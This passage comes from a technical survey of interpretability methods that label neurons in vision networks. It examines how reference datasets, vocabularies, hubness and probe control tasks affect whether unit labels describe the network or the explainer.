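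*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports much the same effect in a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT could suggest a single simple concept in one collection of text and a different pattern in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that each common text collection covers. This fits the explanation that Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected, in which the unit responds to something more complex than any one dataset reveals. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing each hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

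### Concept vectors and class explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which finds a direction in the network's feature space instead of labelling units. For each of 32 concepts, such as "sofa", they fitted a linear probe on each dataset and compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity.

The directions had little in common. The 32 similarities in the appendix have a median of 0.078, which matches the average given in the text, and a mean of 0.0875, which matches the 0.087 given in the figure. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and those for "sofa", "plate" and "rock" were slightly negative. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 512 features typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

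Yet each direction worked well on its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it.

When several features carry the same information, many different directions predict a concept equally well. If features 1 and 2 always have the same value, a classifier using only feature 1 makes the same predictions as one using only feature 2, yet their directions have a similarity of 0. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a penalty that spreads weight evenly over identical features, so exact duplicates can't explain their result. Nearly identical features could, because noise would then affect how the classifier divides the weight.

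Fitting the classifier twice, on separate halves of ADE20k, and comparing the directions would show how much of the difference comes from the fitting. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no such comparison. The closest evidence is the experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues described earlier, where two probes for the same object had an average similarity of 0.62 even though one of them had no examples of the object. Both probes came from Broden images, so linear fits on the same data can have a similarity well above 0.09, but the setups differ too much for a direct comparison. It would also help to know how well the ADE20k direction for "sofa" detects sofas in Pascal. If it works almost as well as Pascal's own direction, the low similarity matters little to someone who only wants to detect sofas.

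The third kind of explanation describes a whole class. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output for each image from the image's concept labels. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

| Scene that the network predicts | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
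| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

With Pascal as the reference dataset, the network appears to recognise hockey arenas by toys and roads, which is implausible. Pascal probably has very few images that the network classifies as a hockey arena, so the linear model picked up whatever those images happened to contain. The two datasets also differ in how they show the same scene. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole bedroom.

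These explanations are the least informative of the three about the network's internals, since the linear model never uses the network's features. The linear model is also fitted with a penalty that favours short explanations. When two concepts usually appear together, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, so small differences between datasets can change which concepts the explanation includes.

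Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how much of the network's behaviour each dataset can reveal. They kept the network's features, discarded its final layer and trained a new one on the reference images to reproduce the network's predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. Any explanation that predicts the output from concept labels should do worse than the new layer, because it has less information. They interpret the scores as a sign that ADE20k is closer to Places365 than Pascal is. That is plausible, but ADE20k is also almost twice as large. With 60% of each dataset used for training, ADE20k has about 32 training images per scene class and Pascal about 17, so part of the gap could come from the amount of data.

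The results support the claim that a label from one dataset can be badly wrong on another, but not the stronger claim that labels never carry over, because at least 54 of the 123 units got the same or a similar label from both datasets. Unit 454, for example, was labelled "car" with a score of 0.218 on ADE20k and 0.156 on Pascal, which makes it more likely that the unit also detects cars in Places365. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting, so the share of units whose labels agree could be quite different for another network or pair of datasets.

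### Output units, for which the right label is known

When labels for a hidden unit disagree, researchers can't tell which one is right. Output units provide clearer evidence because their correct labels are known. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with four sets of reference images, keeping the network, the word list (the 1,000 class names) and the CLIP model the same. This comes much closer to isolating the effect of the images than LaViSE's results do.

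The table shows the percentage of units that got their exact class name under four ways of matching units to words, including the soft objective that Oikarinen and Weng recommend. Under the hard objective, an image either counts fully as an example or doesn't count.

| Reference images | Soft objective | Hard objective | Comparison of rankings | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2 | 23.8 | 36.3 | 8.5 |
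| Broden | 70.5 | 47.1 | 57.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet validation | 95.0 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 95.4 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 11.4 |

Replacing images from the training distribution with Broden lowers the score by about 25 percentage points, and replacing them with CIFAR-100 lowers it by about 49. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 images, as many as the ImageNet validation set, so the number of images can't explain its lower score. Its images cover only 100 classes and are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the target network and CLIP both receive blurry enlargements. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of blur from that of missing content.

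The choice between the soft and hard objectives matters more when the reference images match the model's classes poorly. The soft objective beats the hard one by 8 points with ImageNet images and by more than 22 with Broden and CIFAR-100. When the reference dataset has few good examples of a class, more of a unit's top images show something else, so an objective that tolerates mismatches helps more.

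Adding Broden to the ImageNet images makes almost no difference, probably because CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate each unit most. For a "sea lion" unit, most of these will come from ImageNet however many kitchen pictures are in the pool. So it seems safer to add unsuitable images than to leave out suitable ones, at least if the suitable ones produce the strongest responses.

When labels are chosen from a list of 20,000 common words instead of the class names, they can be close without being exact, so Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence-similarity score to compare them with the class names. Their method scored 0.53 with ImageNet images, 0.39 with Broden and 0.37 with CIFAR-100. Network Dissection scored 0.30 with Broden, and MILAN scored 0.28 with ImageNet images. Oikarinen and Weng's method therefore scored higher with CIFAR-100, its worst reference set here, than MILAN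 did with ImageNet images.

CLIP-Dissect sometimes finds the right name even when the reference dataset has no picture of the thing. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, and still got the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Random guessing among the 118 breeds would give about one correct answer. The images that most activated two heron units included dolphins and dinosaurs. The method works in these cases because CLIP also scores some dolphin pictures higher than others for the word "heron", and its scores partly agree with the unit's activations.

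Coverage is therefore a matter of degree. Weak responses to the wrong images can be enough to identify the right word, provided that the word is on the list and a second model has learned to match it to images. Network Dissection could not do this because it can return only annotated concepts. But more than 60% of the dog labels were still wrong, and someone without the training data would not know which. Output units are also easier to label than hidden units, because training pushed each output unit towards a single nameable class, and a hidden unit may not correspond to one.

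### Two tests of Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues claim that Describe-and-Dissect works with any reference dataset. Their method captions a unit's top-activating images and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions. It then generates ten new images for each candidate and chooses the final description based on how strongly the unit responds to these images and how closely they resemble the original ones. This last step could reduce the dependence on the reference dataset, because it tests the candidates on images outside it. For the accordion unit, generated accordions would activate it more than generated radiators. But the step can only choose among the five candidates, which come from the reference images.

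To support their claim, Bai and colleagues use CIFAR-100 to describe units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They show results for selected units and judge them by eye, without a score. Many of the descriptions from the first two blocks are about colour, such as "green-themed imagery" and "blue-themed oceanic scenes". Almost any collection of photographs contains green and blue things, so these units are a weak test. The word "oceanic" may also come from CIFAR-100, which has several kinds of sea animal, rather than from what the unit responds to. The claim needs a quantitative comparison, because the same images made CLIP-Dissect much worse at describing output units. Bai and colleagues list among their limitations that the choice of reference dataset matters when comparing methods.

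Their other experiment shows a different kind of failure. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset into ten types of land cover, and described its units with a mixture of EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden images. About 850 of the 2,048 units in the last block (41.65%) received the description "fishing". Removing all of these units left the network's accuracy at 95.26%, with no change for any of the ten classes.

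Bai and colleagues conclude that the "fishing" units are irrelevant to the task. That seems right, but the label is probably uninformative too. If removing 850 units changes nothing, they were most likely almost inactive on satellite images. Their strongest responses would then come from the everyday photographs, which the network never had to classify, and "fishing" would describe those responses. The reference dataset contained the training images, so coverage was not the problem. Its other images determined the labels by producing activations that the training images did not.

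The choice of reference images matters to a disagreement about whether an explanation should hold for all inputs. Bai and colleagues argue that it should. In their view, a unit labelled "car" should respond to every kind of car, and otherwise the label should be more specific. Ramaswamy and colleagues would limit each explanation to images like the reference images used to produce it. Describing behaviour on all inputs is a reasonable goal for a unit that the network uses. But a unit that never activates on satellite images does nothing in a satellite-image task, and a label based on holiday photographs hides that.

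### When different images make a unit easier to understand

Images from outside the training data can also help. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that classifies 200 species of bird. Concept Relevance Propagation traces a prediction backwards through the network and calculates how much each unit contributed to it. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the units it identified included two that Achtibat and colleagues call "red spot" and "dots".

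The supplementary material shows example images for these two units, first from the bird dataset alone and then with ImageNet images added. The units are easier to understand with the mixed set. When all the top-activating images show birds, a person can't easily tell whether a unit responds to the colour red, a red patch on the head or a particular family of woodpeckers. If red objects that are not birds also activate the unit, only the colour explanation remains. The evidence is just two units and an impression of the pictures, but the reasoning is sound, because separating things that always occur together in the training data requires images in which they occur apart.

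The satellite network shows the risk of using extra images. They help if they activate a unit for the same reason the training images do, but they mislead if the training images leave that unit inactive. Achtibat and colleagues partly guard against this by choosing example images according to a unit's contribution to a prediction instead of its activation. They report that strong activation does not always mean a large contribution, since later layers may make little use of the unit's response. Choosing by contribution leaves out images where this happens. This works only when the prediction is meaningful. A bird classifier has to name a bird species even for a picture of a fire engine, so a unit's contribution to that prediction may reveal little about how the classifier recognises birds.

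Hernandez and colleagues' audit of networks trained on blurred faces, described earlier, also benefited from reference images unlike the training data. With blurred images, the patches that activate a face unit would have shown blurred heads. MILAN might have described these as "people" or "heads", and the search for face words would then have missed the unit. Using unblurred images also made the comparison with ordinary ImageNet networks fairer. If Hernandez and colleagues had explained each group of networks with its own training images, the difference in the number of face units could have come from the images instead of the networks.

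## Concepts that the reference dataset does not name

Even with well-chosen reference images, a unit can get a wrong label or none if the annotators never named what it responds to. Suppose a unit detects spider webs, and the annotators marked spiders but not webs. In each picture the unit selects the whole web. If half of the pictures also show a spider that fills a tenth of the web, the IoU for "spider" is 0.1/2, or 0.05, which passes Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. The unit is then called a spider detector, although it responds just as strongly to an empty web. If the spiders were slightly smaller, the unit would get no label.

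With a closed vocabulary, a concept that the reference dataset does not name gets either a wrong word or none. Methods with an open vocabulary, such as LaViSE, MILAN and DeViL, can do better in principle. LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues applied to DINOv3, also proposes concepts from outside a fixed list. An open vocabulary does not guarantee that the proposed words are right.

### LaViSE's held-out categories

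Yang and colleagues tested this by training the explainer on a random 70% of Visual Genome's 1,208 categories and holding out the other 30%, about 360, for it to discover. They assumed that the user has a list of all the concepts that can occur, so the explainer apparently had to choose among 1,208 names rather than GloVe's 400,000 words. When they varied the share of categories used in training, recall of the held-out concepts rose in proportion to that share.

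One would expect this, because the more categories the explainer has learned, the more likely a hidden one is to have a close relative among them, as "truck" has in "car". Yang and colleagues conclude that LaViSE discovers more unseen concepts with a more comprehensive reference dataset. This is true of the share of hidden concepts it finds, but not necessarily of the number. With 30% of the categories in training, about 850 are left to discover, and with 90%, only about 120. Recall would have to be about seven times higher in the second case to yield the same number of discoveries.

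The test is also easier than the situation it simulates, because Yang and colleagues hid the concepts' names but kept the images. A photograph with a hidden "hat" label still shows the hat, often inside the box labeled "man", so the explainer's training inputs included activations caused by hats. A concept missing from the reference images would be harder to name.

Another difficulty is that a correct new word can come from the text used to train GloVe. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reference dataset that names "football" but not "stadium" or "referee". An explainer that has learned to recognise footballs will output a vector near "football". The vector for "stadium" is probably close by, because the two words occur in similar texts, so the explainer could add "stadium" to the label of a filter that responds only to the ball. If the picture happens to contain a stadium, the explainer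 will seem to have discovered that the filter detects stadiums.

Yang and colleagues also used the explainer trained on 70% of the categories with their set of photographs by US politicians who ran in the 2018 election. They show examples of filters that received words from outside the training categories, and judge these words to be more accurate. They give no score, which would be hard to compute without object annotations. In their COCO experiment on gender, the explainer found "food", which is not one of COCO's 80 categories. But COCO does name pizzas, sandwiches and bananas, so the explainer only had to generalize from particular foods. That is useful, but a much smaller step than going from household objects to medical terms, for example.

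### Why a mapping can misplace unseen concepts

Zero-shot learning means recognising classes without any labelled examples of them. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition*, a survey from 2017, names two intrinsic problems with it, projection domain shift and hubness, both of which could affect LaViSE.

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning*, identified projection domain shift using a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, each with a list of 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a tail. A program learns to predict the attributes from images of 40 of the animals, then must recognise the other ten by comparing its predictions with their lists. The 40 include zebras but not pigs. Both animals have tails, but a pig's tail looks very different from a zebra's, so a tail detector trained on zebras and similar animals works badly on pigs. Many of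 the pig's other attributes have the same problem. When Fu and colleagues plotted the predictions, those for zebras lay close to the zebra's true list, while those for pigs lay far from the pig's.

An invented example with two attributes, a tail and hooves, shows how this produces a wrong name. The pig's list is (1, 1) and the chimpanzee's is (0, 0). If the detectors respond weakly to a picture of a pig and predict (0.2, 0.4), the distance to "pig" is 1.0 and the distance to "chimpanzee" is 0.45, so the program outputs "chimpanzee".

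In LaViSE, word vectors play the role of the attribute list. The explainer learns where to place the features of annotated objects, but its training does not correct where it places the features of other objects. This problem differs from the shift between reference images and training images, because it can occur even when the reference dataset is the training data $D$ itself, if only some of the objects in it are annotated.

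Fu and colleagues reduced the shift by using unlabelled images of the unseen classes. They aligned the images' visual features with their predicted attributes and word vectors, and reported better recognition on three image and video benchmarks. Someone with unlabelled images from the target network's domain could try a similar method. According to the survey, this approach assumes access to all the test images at once, an assumption that fails if new classes appear later.

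### Words that are close to everything

The other problem, hubness, is that some words are near neighbours of a great many vectors. *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni, 2014) measures this with $N_k$, the number of mapped vectors that have a given word among their $k$ nearest neighbours. A word with a high $N_k$ is called a hub.

Hubs occur in any space with many dimensions, but mapping vectors in from another space makes them worse. Dinu and colleagues took 5,000 words with 100 ImageNet pictures each, fitted a linear map from image features to word vectors on 4,000 of the words, and tested it on the other 1,000. The worst hub was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 35 test concepts when they used the true word vectors, and of 190 when they used vectors mapped from images. The nearest of the 5,000 words was correct for only 1.0% of the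 test images, though guessing would get 0.02%.

The hubs can be very odd words. When Dinu and colleagues mapped English words to Italian ones, the date "11/09/2002" was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words and was chosen as the translation of "backwardness". GloVe's 400,000 entries probably include similar strings. The entity list provided with Yang and colleagues' code would exclude most of them, but ordinary words can be hubs too.

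Dinu and colleagues correct for hubs by ranking the images by their similarity to each word. For a given image, they then choose the word for which it ranks highest, rather than the word nearest to it. The table gives invented similarities for three images and three words.

| Image | "lamp" | "stool" | "indoors" | Nearest word | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | indoors | lamp |
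| A stool | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.52 | indoors | stool |
| A living room | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.70 | indoors | indoors |

"Indoors" is the nearest word for every image. But the lamp image ranks first in the "lamp" column and second in the "indoors" column, so the correction chooses "lamp". In the image experiment, the correction lowered the count for the worst hub from 190 to 20 but raised accuracy only from 1.0% to 1.5%, so hubs were only a small part of why so few images got the right word.

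LaViSE may produce hubs because it maps features into the space of words. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) shows that mapping in the opposite direction, from words to examples, reduces hubs. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) traces the difference to the fitting method, which pulls the mapped vectors towards the origin, so that words near the origin become neighbours of many of them. This cause should matter less for LaViSE, whose word vectors all have length 1. However, Dinu and colleagues found hubs even when they compared vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

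LaViSE's ranking loss probably helps with hubs. In a preliminary translation experiment, Dinu and colleagues got 38.4% of words right with a ranking loss, compared with at most 30.3% with their original fitting method. The correction for hubs still raised the result to 40.6%, so the ranking loss had not removed the problem.

LaViSE's vote over the top-activating images could make hubs more harmful, because it favours words that are close to everything. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both subtract a term to penalise words that fit many units, but LaViSE does not.

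Yang and colleagues don't report measuring hubness or projection domain shift in LaViSE, and the results above come from classification and translation. Both would be easy to measure. Counting how many of a layer's filters receive each word would reveal hubs. To test for projection domain shift, one could give the explainer regions that Visual Genome's annotators have marked as showing held-out objects. The shift would appear as outputs that are further from the correct words than they are for the trained categories.

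### MILAN's failures on unfamiliar concepts

MILAN composes descriptions instead of searching a word space, but it can use only what its captioner has learned. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows examples of the resulting errors. MILAN labeled one unit "noodle dishes", which Hernandez and colleagues present as a case of brass instruments mistaken for noodles. Yet the human description was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", so the unit responded to a mixture that included food. MILAN was wrong about the instruments, but no short phrase would have covered everything the unit responded to. For another unit, which responded to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN left out the cupcakes.

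The unit that people described as "sea life" and MILAN as "similar color patterns" is a clearer case of a missing concept. Hernandez and colleagues attribute such vague descriptions to concepts missing from the captioner's training set. This failure is safer for a reader than "noodle dishes", because the reader can see that a vague label carries little information. In a third example, people described the highlighted regions as "the crowd" and MILAN labeled them "athletes". Here the captioner had a suitable word for something in the pictures but applied it to the wrong part of them.

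More descriptions of sea animals would probably help with the vague label, but a larger vocabulary would not fix a captioner that does not use the highlighting.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that many names already in the reference dataset are unsuitable for explanations, so adding more may not solve the problem of missing names. Someone who explains the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" assumes that the network first learned to detect beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms. If beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, they reason, the network can't have done this. They conclude that a correct explanation can use only concepts that are easy to learn.

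To measure learnability, they fitted a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For the scene classes, they used the accuracy of the Places365 network itself. The measure was normalised average precision, which is high if images with the concept rank above those without it and adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. For CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

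They also used an existing method that breaks a prediction down into concepts to explain ten randomly chosen scenes. For every scene, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. The table shows three of the ten scenes, with scores in per cent.

| Scene | Score | Top five concepts and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | Toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
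| Kitchen | 33.9 | Work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Water park | 38.3 | Roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on features that another network had learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a Places365 network instead, which removes part of this objection. But those features were still learned by training on scenes, and many Broden concepts have few example images. A low score therefore shows only that a linear classifier could not find the concept in these features with these examples. A network might still learn the concept easily, or an earlier layer might have detected it and passed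 on only what was useful for naming the scene.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a network can recognise a class reliably from several concepts that it detects badly. Suppose that five objects appear in every bathroom and nowhere else. The network has a detector for each object, which fires in 60% of the images with the object and 10% of the others, and the detectors make their errors independently. If one image in 365 shows a bathroom, only 1.6% of the images in which a given detector fires contain its object. But at least three of the five detectors fire in 68% of bathrooms and only 0.9% of other images. If the network classifies an image as a bathroom whenever at least three detectors fire, it is right for 18% of those images, compared with 1.6% for each object detector.

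So learnability is not a necessary condition for a correct explanation. Following the advice strictly would also remove all five concepts from the explanation of "bathroom", including the toilet and the shower, and leave only roller coasters, hot tubs and playgrounds to explain "water park". A weaker version of the argument does hold. If a concept can't be found in a network's features, the later layers can't be using it, and a high weight for that concept probably reflects other things that tend to appear in the same pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues raise this concern, writing that these methods sometimes learn correlations instead of causes.

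Judging by the scores, the vocabulary may be poorly suited to labeling single units. An explainer can learn little about a network from concepts that the network's features barely distinguish, and annotating thousands more concepts of the same kind will not help much.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that people identify concepts less accurately when they have more to check. Their 125 participants correctly identified 72% of the concepts present in an image when checking 8 concepts, and 57% when checking 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. This limits how many concepts an explanation should show, but an explainer can still search more words than that, because a unit's label usually contains only a few of them.

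### A skin-lesion model

In a specialised domain, the general-purpose models used to name concepts may lack the right words. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (April 2026) met this problem in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* when they labelled components that a second network had extracted from the activations of WhyLesion-CLIP, a vision-language model for skin lesions. Their method compares the images that activate a component with similar images that do not.

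1. Collect the images that activate the unit most.
2. For each one, find the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than average. A CLIP-like encoder measures the similarity.
3. Show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what appears in the first set but not in the second. The answers become candidate labels, in addition to any existing list.
4. Remove from each activating image's vector some of what it shares with its partner.
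5. Average the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and choose the candidate whose word vector fits the average best.

If $x^+$ is the vector of an activating image and $x^-$ that of its partner, both of length 1, the fourth step computes

$$v = x^+ - \gamma\,\langle x^+, x^-\rangle\, x^-$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much to remove, from nothing at 0 to the whole shared component at 1. Suppose a unit detects cartons, but most of the cartons in the dataset have a cat in them. Let (1, 0) be the vector for "cat" and (0, 1) the vector for "carton". The activating image is at (0.8, 0.6), and its partner, a cat without a carton, is at (1, 0).

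| $\gamma$ | Vector $v$ | Fit with "cat" | Fit with "carton" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | Cat |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | Carton |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | Carton |

In experiments on everyday photographs, the method found "spider web" for a unit that others had labelled "spider" or "garden spider". But subtracting too much can produce a wrong label. For a unit that detects elephants, the partner images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed what the animals have in common, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

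These experiments also suggest that even a very long fixed list of object names was missing a better description for nearly half of the 200 ResNet-50 units. The list held the class names of ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with many thousands of classes. When Bouanani and colleagues added the generated candidates, the method selected one of them for 95 units. They then generated images from each label and measured how strongly these images activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. The average rose from 34% to 41% with the added candidates.

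For the skin-lesion model, the existing list had only eight diagnoses. The general vision-language models from the earlier experiments tended to produce generic, non-medical labels, so Bouanani and colleagues generated the candidate labels with GPT-5.2 instead. They scored the labels with DermLIP, a dermatology vision-language model that rates how well a label fits each image. The table shows the average correlation, multiplied by 100, between these ratings and the activations of 64 units.

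| Method of choosing the label | Eight diagnoses | With candidates from activating images | With candidates from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens (no subtraction) | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, $\gamma = 1$ | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

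The new method with half subtraction scored highest, but it led CLIP-Dissect by only 2.4 points, and each score has a standard error of more than 2. With only 64 units, the two methods could be equally good. Better candidates helped more consistently, since every method did best with candidates from both sets. The benefit was small for CLIP-Dissect, which did almost as well with the eight diagnoses.

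Full subtraction did poorly because skin images look so alike. The average similarity between activating images and their partners was 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction removes 0.96², or 92%, of each vector's squared length, along with much of the encoder's information about the image. The similarity also makes it easy to label a unit by the type of picture. Several methods labelled one unit "trichoscopic close-up", which describes a photographic technique. The partner images were close-ups of the same type, so that label could not distinguish the activating images from them. The new method produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

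This study used only images from ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 skin-lesion images, so it does not test the use of everyday photographs to explain a medical network. But it shows that images from the right domain are not enough, since Bouanani and colleagues also needed medical words and models that could connect those words with skin images. A general reference dataset such as Broden provides none of these. An open vocabulary would not make up for that, because a general model may have learned the term "nail streaks" from text without learning what they look like.

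Depending on specialised models also makes the result harder to check. If DermLIP does not recognise a feature, a correct label for that feature gets a low score. Bouanani and colleagues did not have dermatologists assess the labels, and they write that such assessment is especially important in medicine.

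## Whether the words describe the network or come from the explainer

An explainer learns from annotated images, and often from a lot of text. Much of what it learns, such as that lamps stand next to beds, has nothing to do with the target network. It can therefore give a unit a plausible label while making little use of the network's features.

How to test for this depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Someone who labels a unit "lamp" may be making any of three claims:

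- **Decodability:** the layer's features contain enough information to tell whether the image shows a lamp.
- **Response:** the unit is active when there is a lamp and inactive otherwise.
- **Use:** the network's output depends on whether there is a lamp.

A concept can be perfectly decodable even if the other two claims are false. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the network's score for "bedroom" is A + B.

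| Image | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Bedroom score, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and lamp | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bed, no lamp | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Lamp, no bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe can decode lamps without error, because A − B is 1 when a lamp is present and −1 when it isn't. But neither unit is a lamp detector, since unit A responds as strongly to a bed alone as to a lamp alone. The bedroom score depends only on the bed, so the network doesn't use lamps.

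DeViL and Text-to-Concept mainly provide evidence that concepts can be decoded from the network's features, while Network Dissection measures how individual units respond to concepts. LaViSE falls between the two, because its filter attention gives the explainer a reweighted version of the whole layer. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires changing the network or the image and observing the output.

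### LaViSE on a network with random weights

Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to a network with random weights to check whether it finds meaning where there is none. The table shows automatic recall, the share of correct concepts that appear among the label's top words.

| Words counted | Network trained on ImageNet | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.226 | 0.009 |
| Top 10 | 0.302 | 0.025 |
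| Top 20 | 0.373 | 0.034 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the explainer explains only what the network's features capture. The result rules out the worst case, in which the procedure gives good scores to any network. But the control can't support their stronger conclusion, because the correct answers also changed.

A concept counts as correct if its mask overlaps the region where the unit is active, and that region depends on the network under test. Suppose an explainer ignores the features and labels every unit "man, tree, window, sign, shirt". Some of these words will be right for a trained network, because many of its units respond to people and objects. In a random network, the active regions may be scattered patches that match few annotated boxes, so the same words would almost never be right. The score would fall sharply even though the explainer's output was the same. The formula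 for recall also divides by the number of correct concepts, and Yang and colleagues don't state how they score an image that has none. If they score it as zero, a random network could get a low score whatever the explainer's output.

A cleaner control would use the trained network to select the images and regions in both cases, so that the correct concepts stay the same. The explainer would then receive the trained network's features for those regions in one case and the random network's features in the other, so any drop in the score would come from the features.

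Automatic recall is also a poor measure for this purpose. In the whole-image condition, which uses the unit only to select images, top-5 recall was 0.160 for the same ImageNet network, or 71% of the full method's score. Human raters separated the two conditions much more clearly, so repeating the random-weights control with them would have been more informative. Scoring each unit's words against another unit's regions would also take little compute. If the score barely fell, the words would describe the pictures in general and not the unit.

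### Control tasks for probes

Random weights don't always give such low scores, because an untrained network can pass on much of the information in its input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vector that the language model ELMo produces for that word in a sentence. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was right for 97.2% of words. When the layers that combine a word with its context had random weights, a linear probe was still right for 96.3%. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can repeat the part of speech it learned for that word in training.

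Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

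| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout did not help. This is a reason for caution about DeViL, which combines a large translator with dropout, although Dani and colleagues use dropout for a different purpose.

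For images, random groups of objects would make a better control than random names. If LaViSE were trained to call every lamp "river" and every dog "spoon", it would still have to recognise lamps and dogs, so success would only confirm that they are decodable. Suppose instead that an explainer can sort image regions into vehicles, furniture and animals. Either the network's features group the objects this way, or the explainer recognises cars, chairs and dogs individually and learned the grouping from the annotations. If it can sort the same objects equally well into arbitrary groups, its success with the real groups is no evidence that the network uses them.

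*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks can be trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them for every word that occurred in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the language model has random weights, so it depends on the features as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's own experiments, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags also varied with the features, from 71.2% with ELMo's first layer to 65.2% with its second, which they attribute to words being harder to identify from the second layer. Selectivity is therefore more convincing for comparing probes on the same features than for comparing networks. It remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging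 a probe's accuracy.

### Which scores detect a wrong label for a unit

Even a very selective probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from the network's activations. Saying that a unit responds to a concept means that the unit is active where the concept appears and inactive elsewhere. Many evaluations test only one of these two claims.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds to pets. Across six images, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

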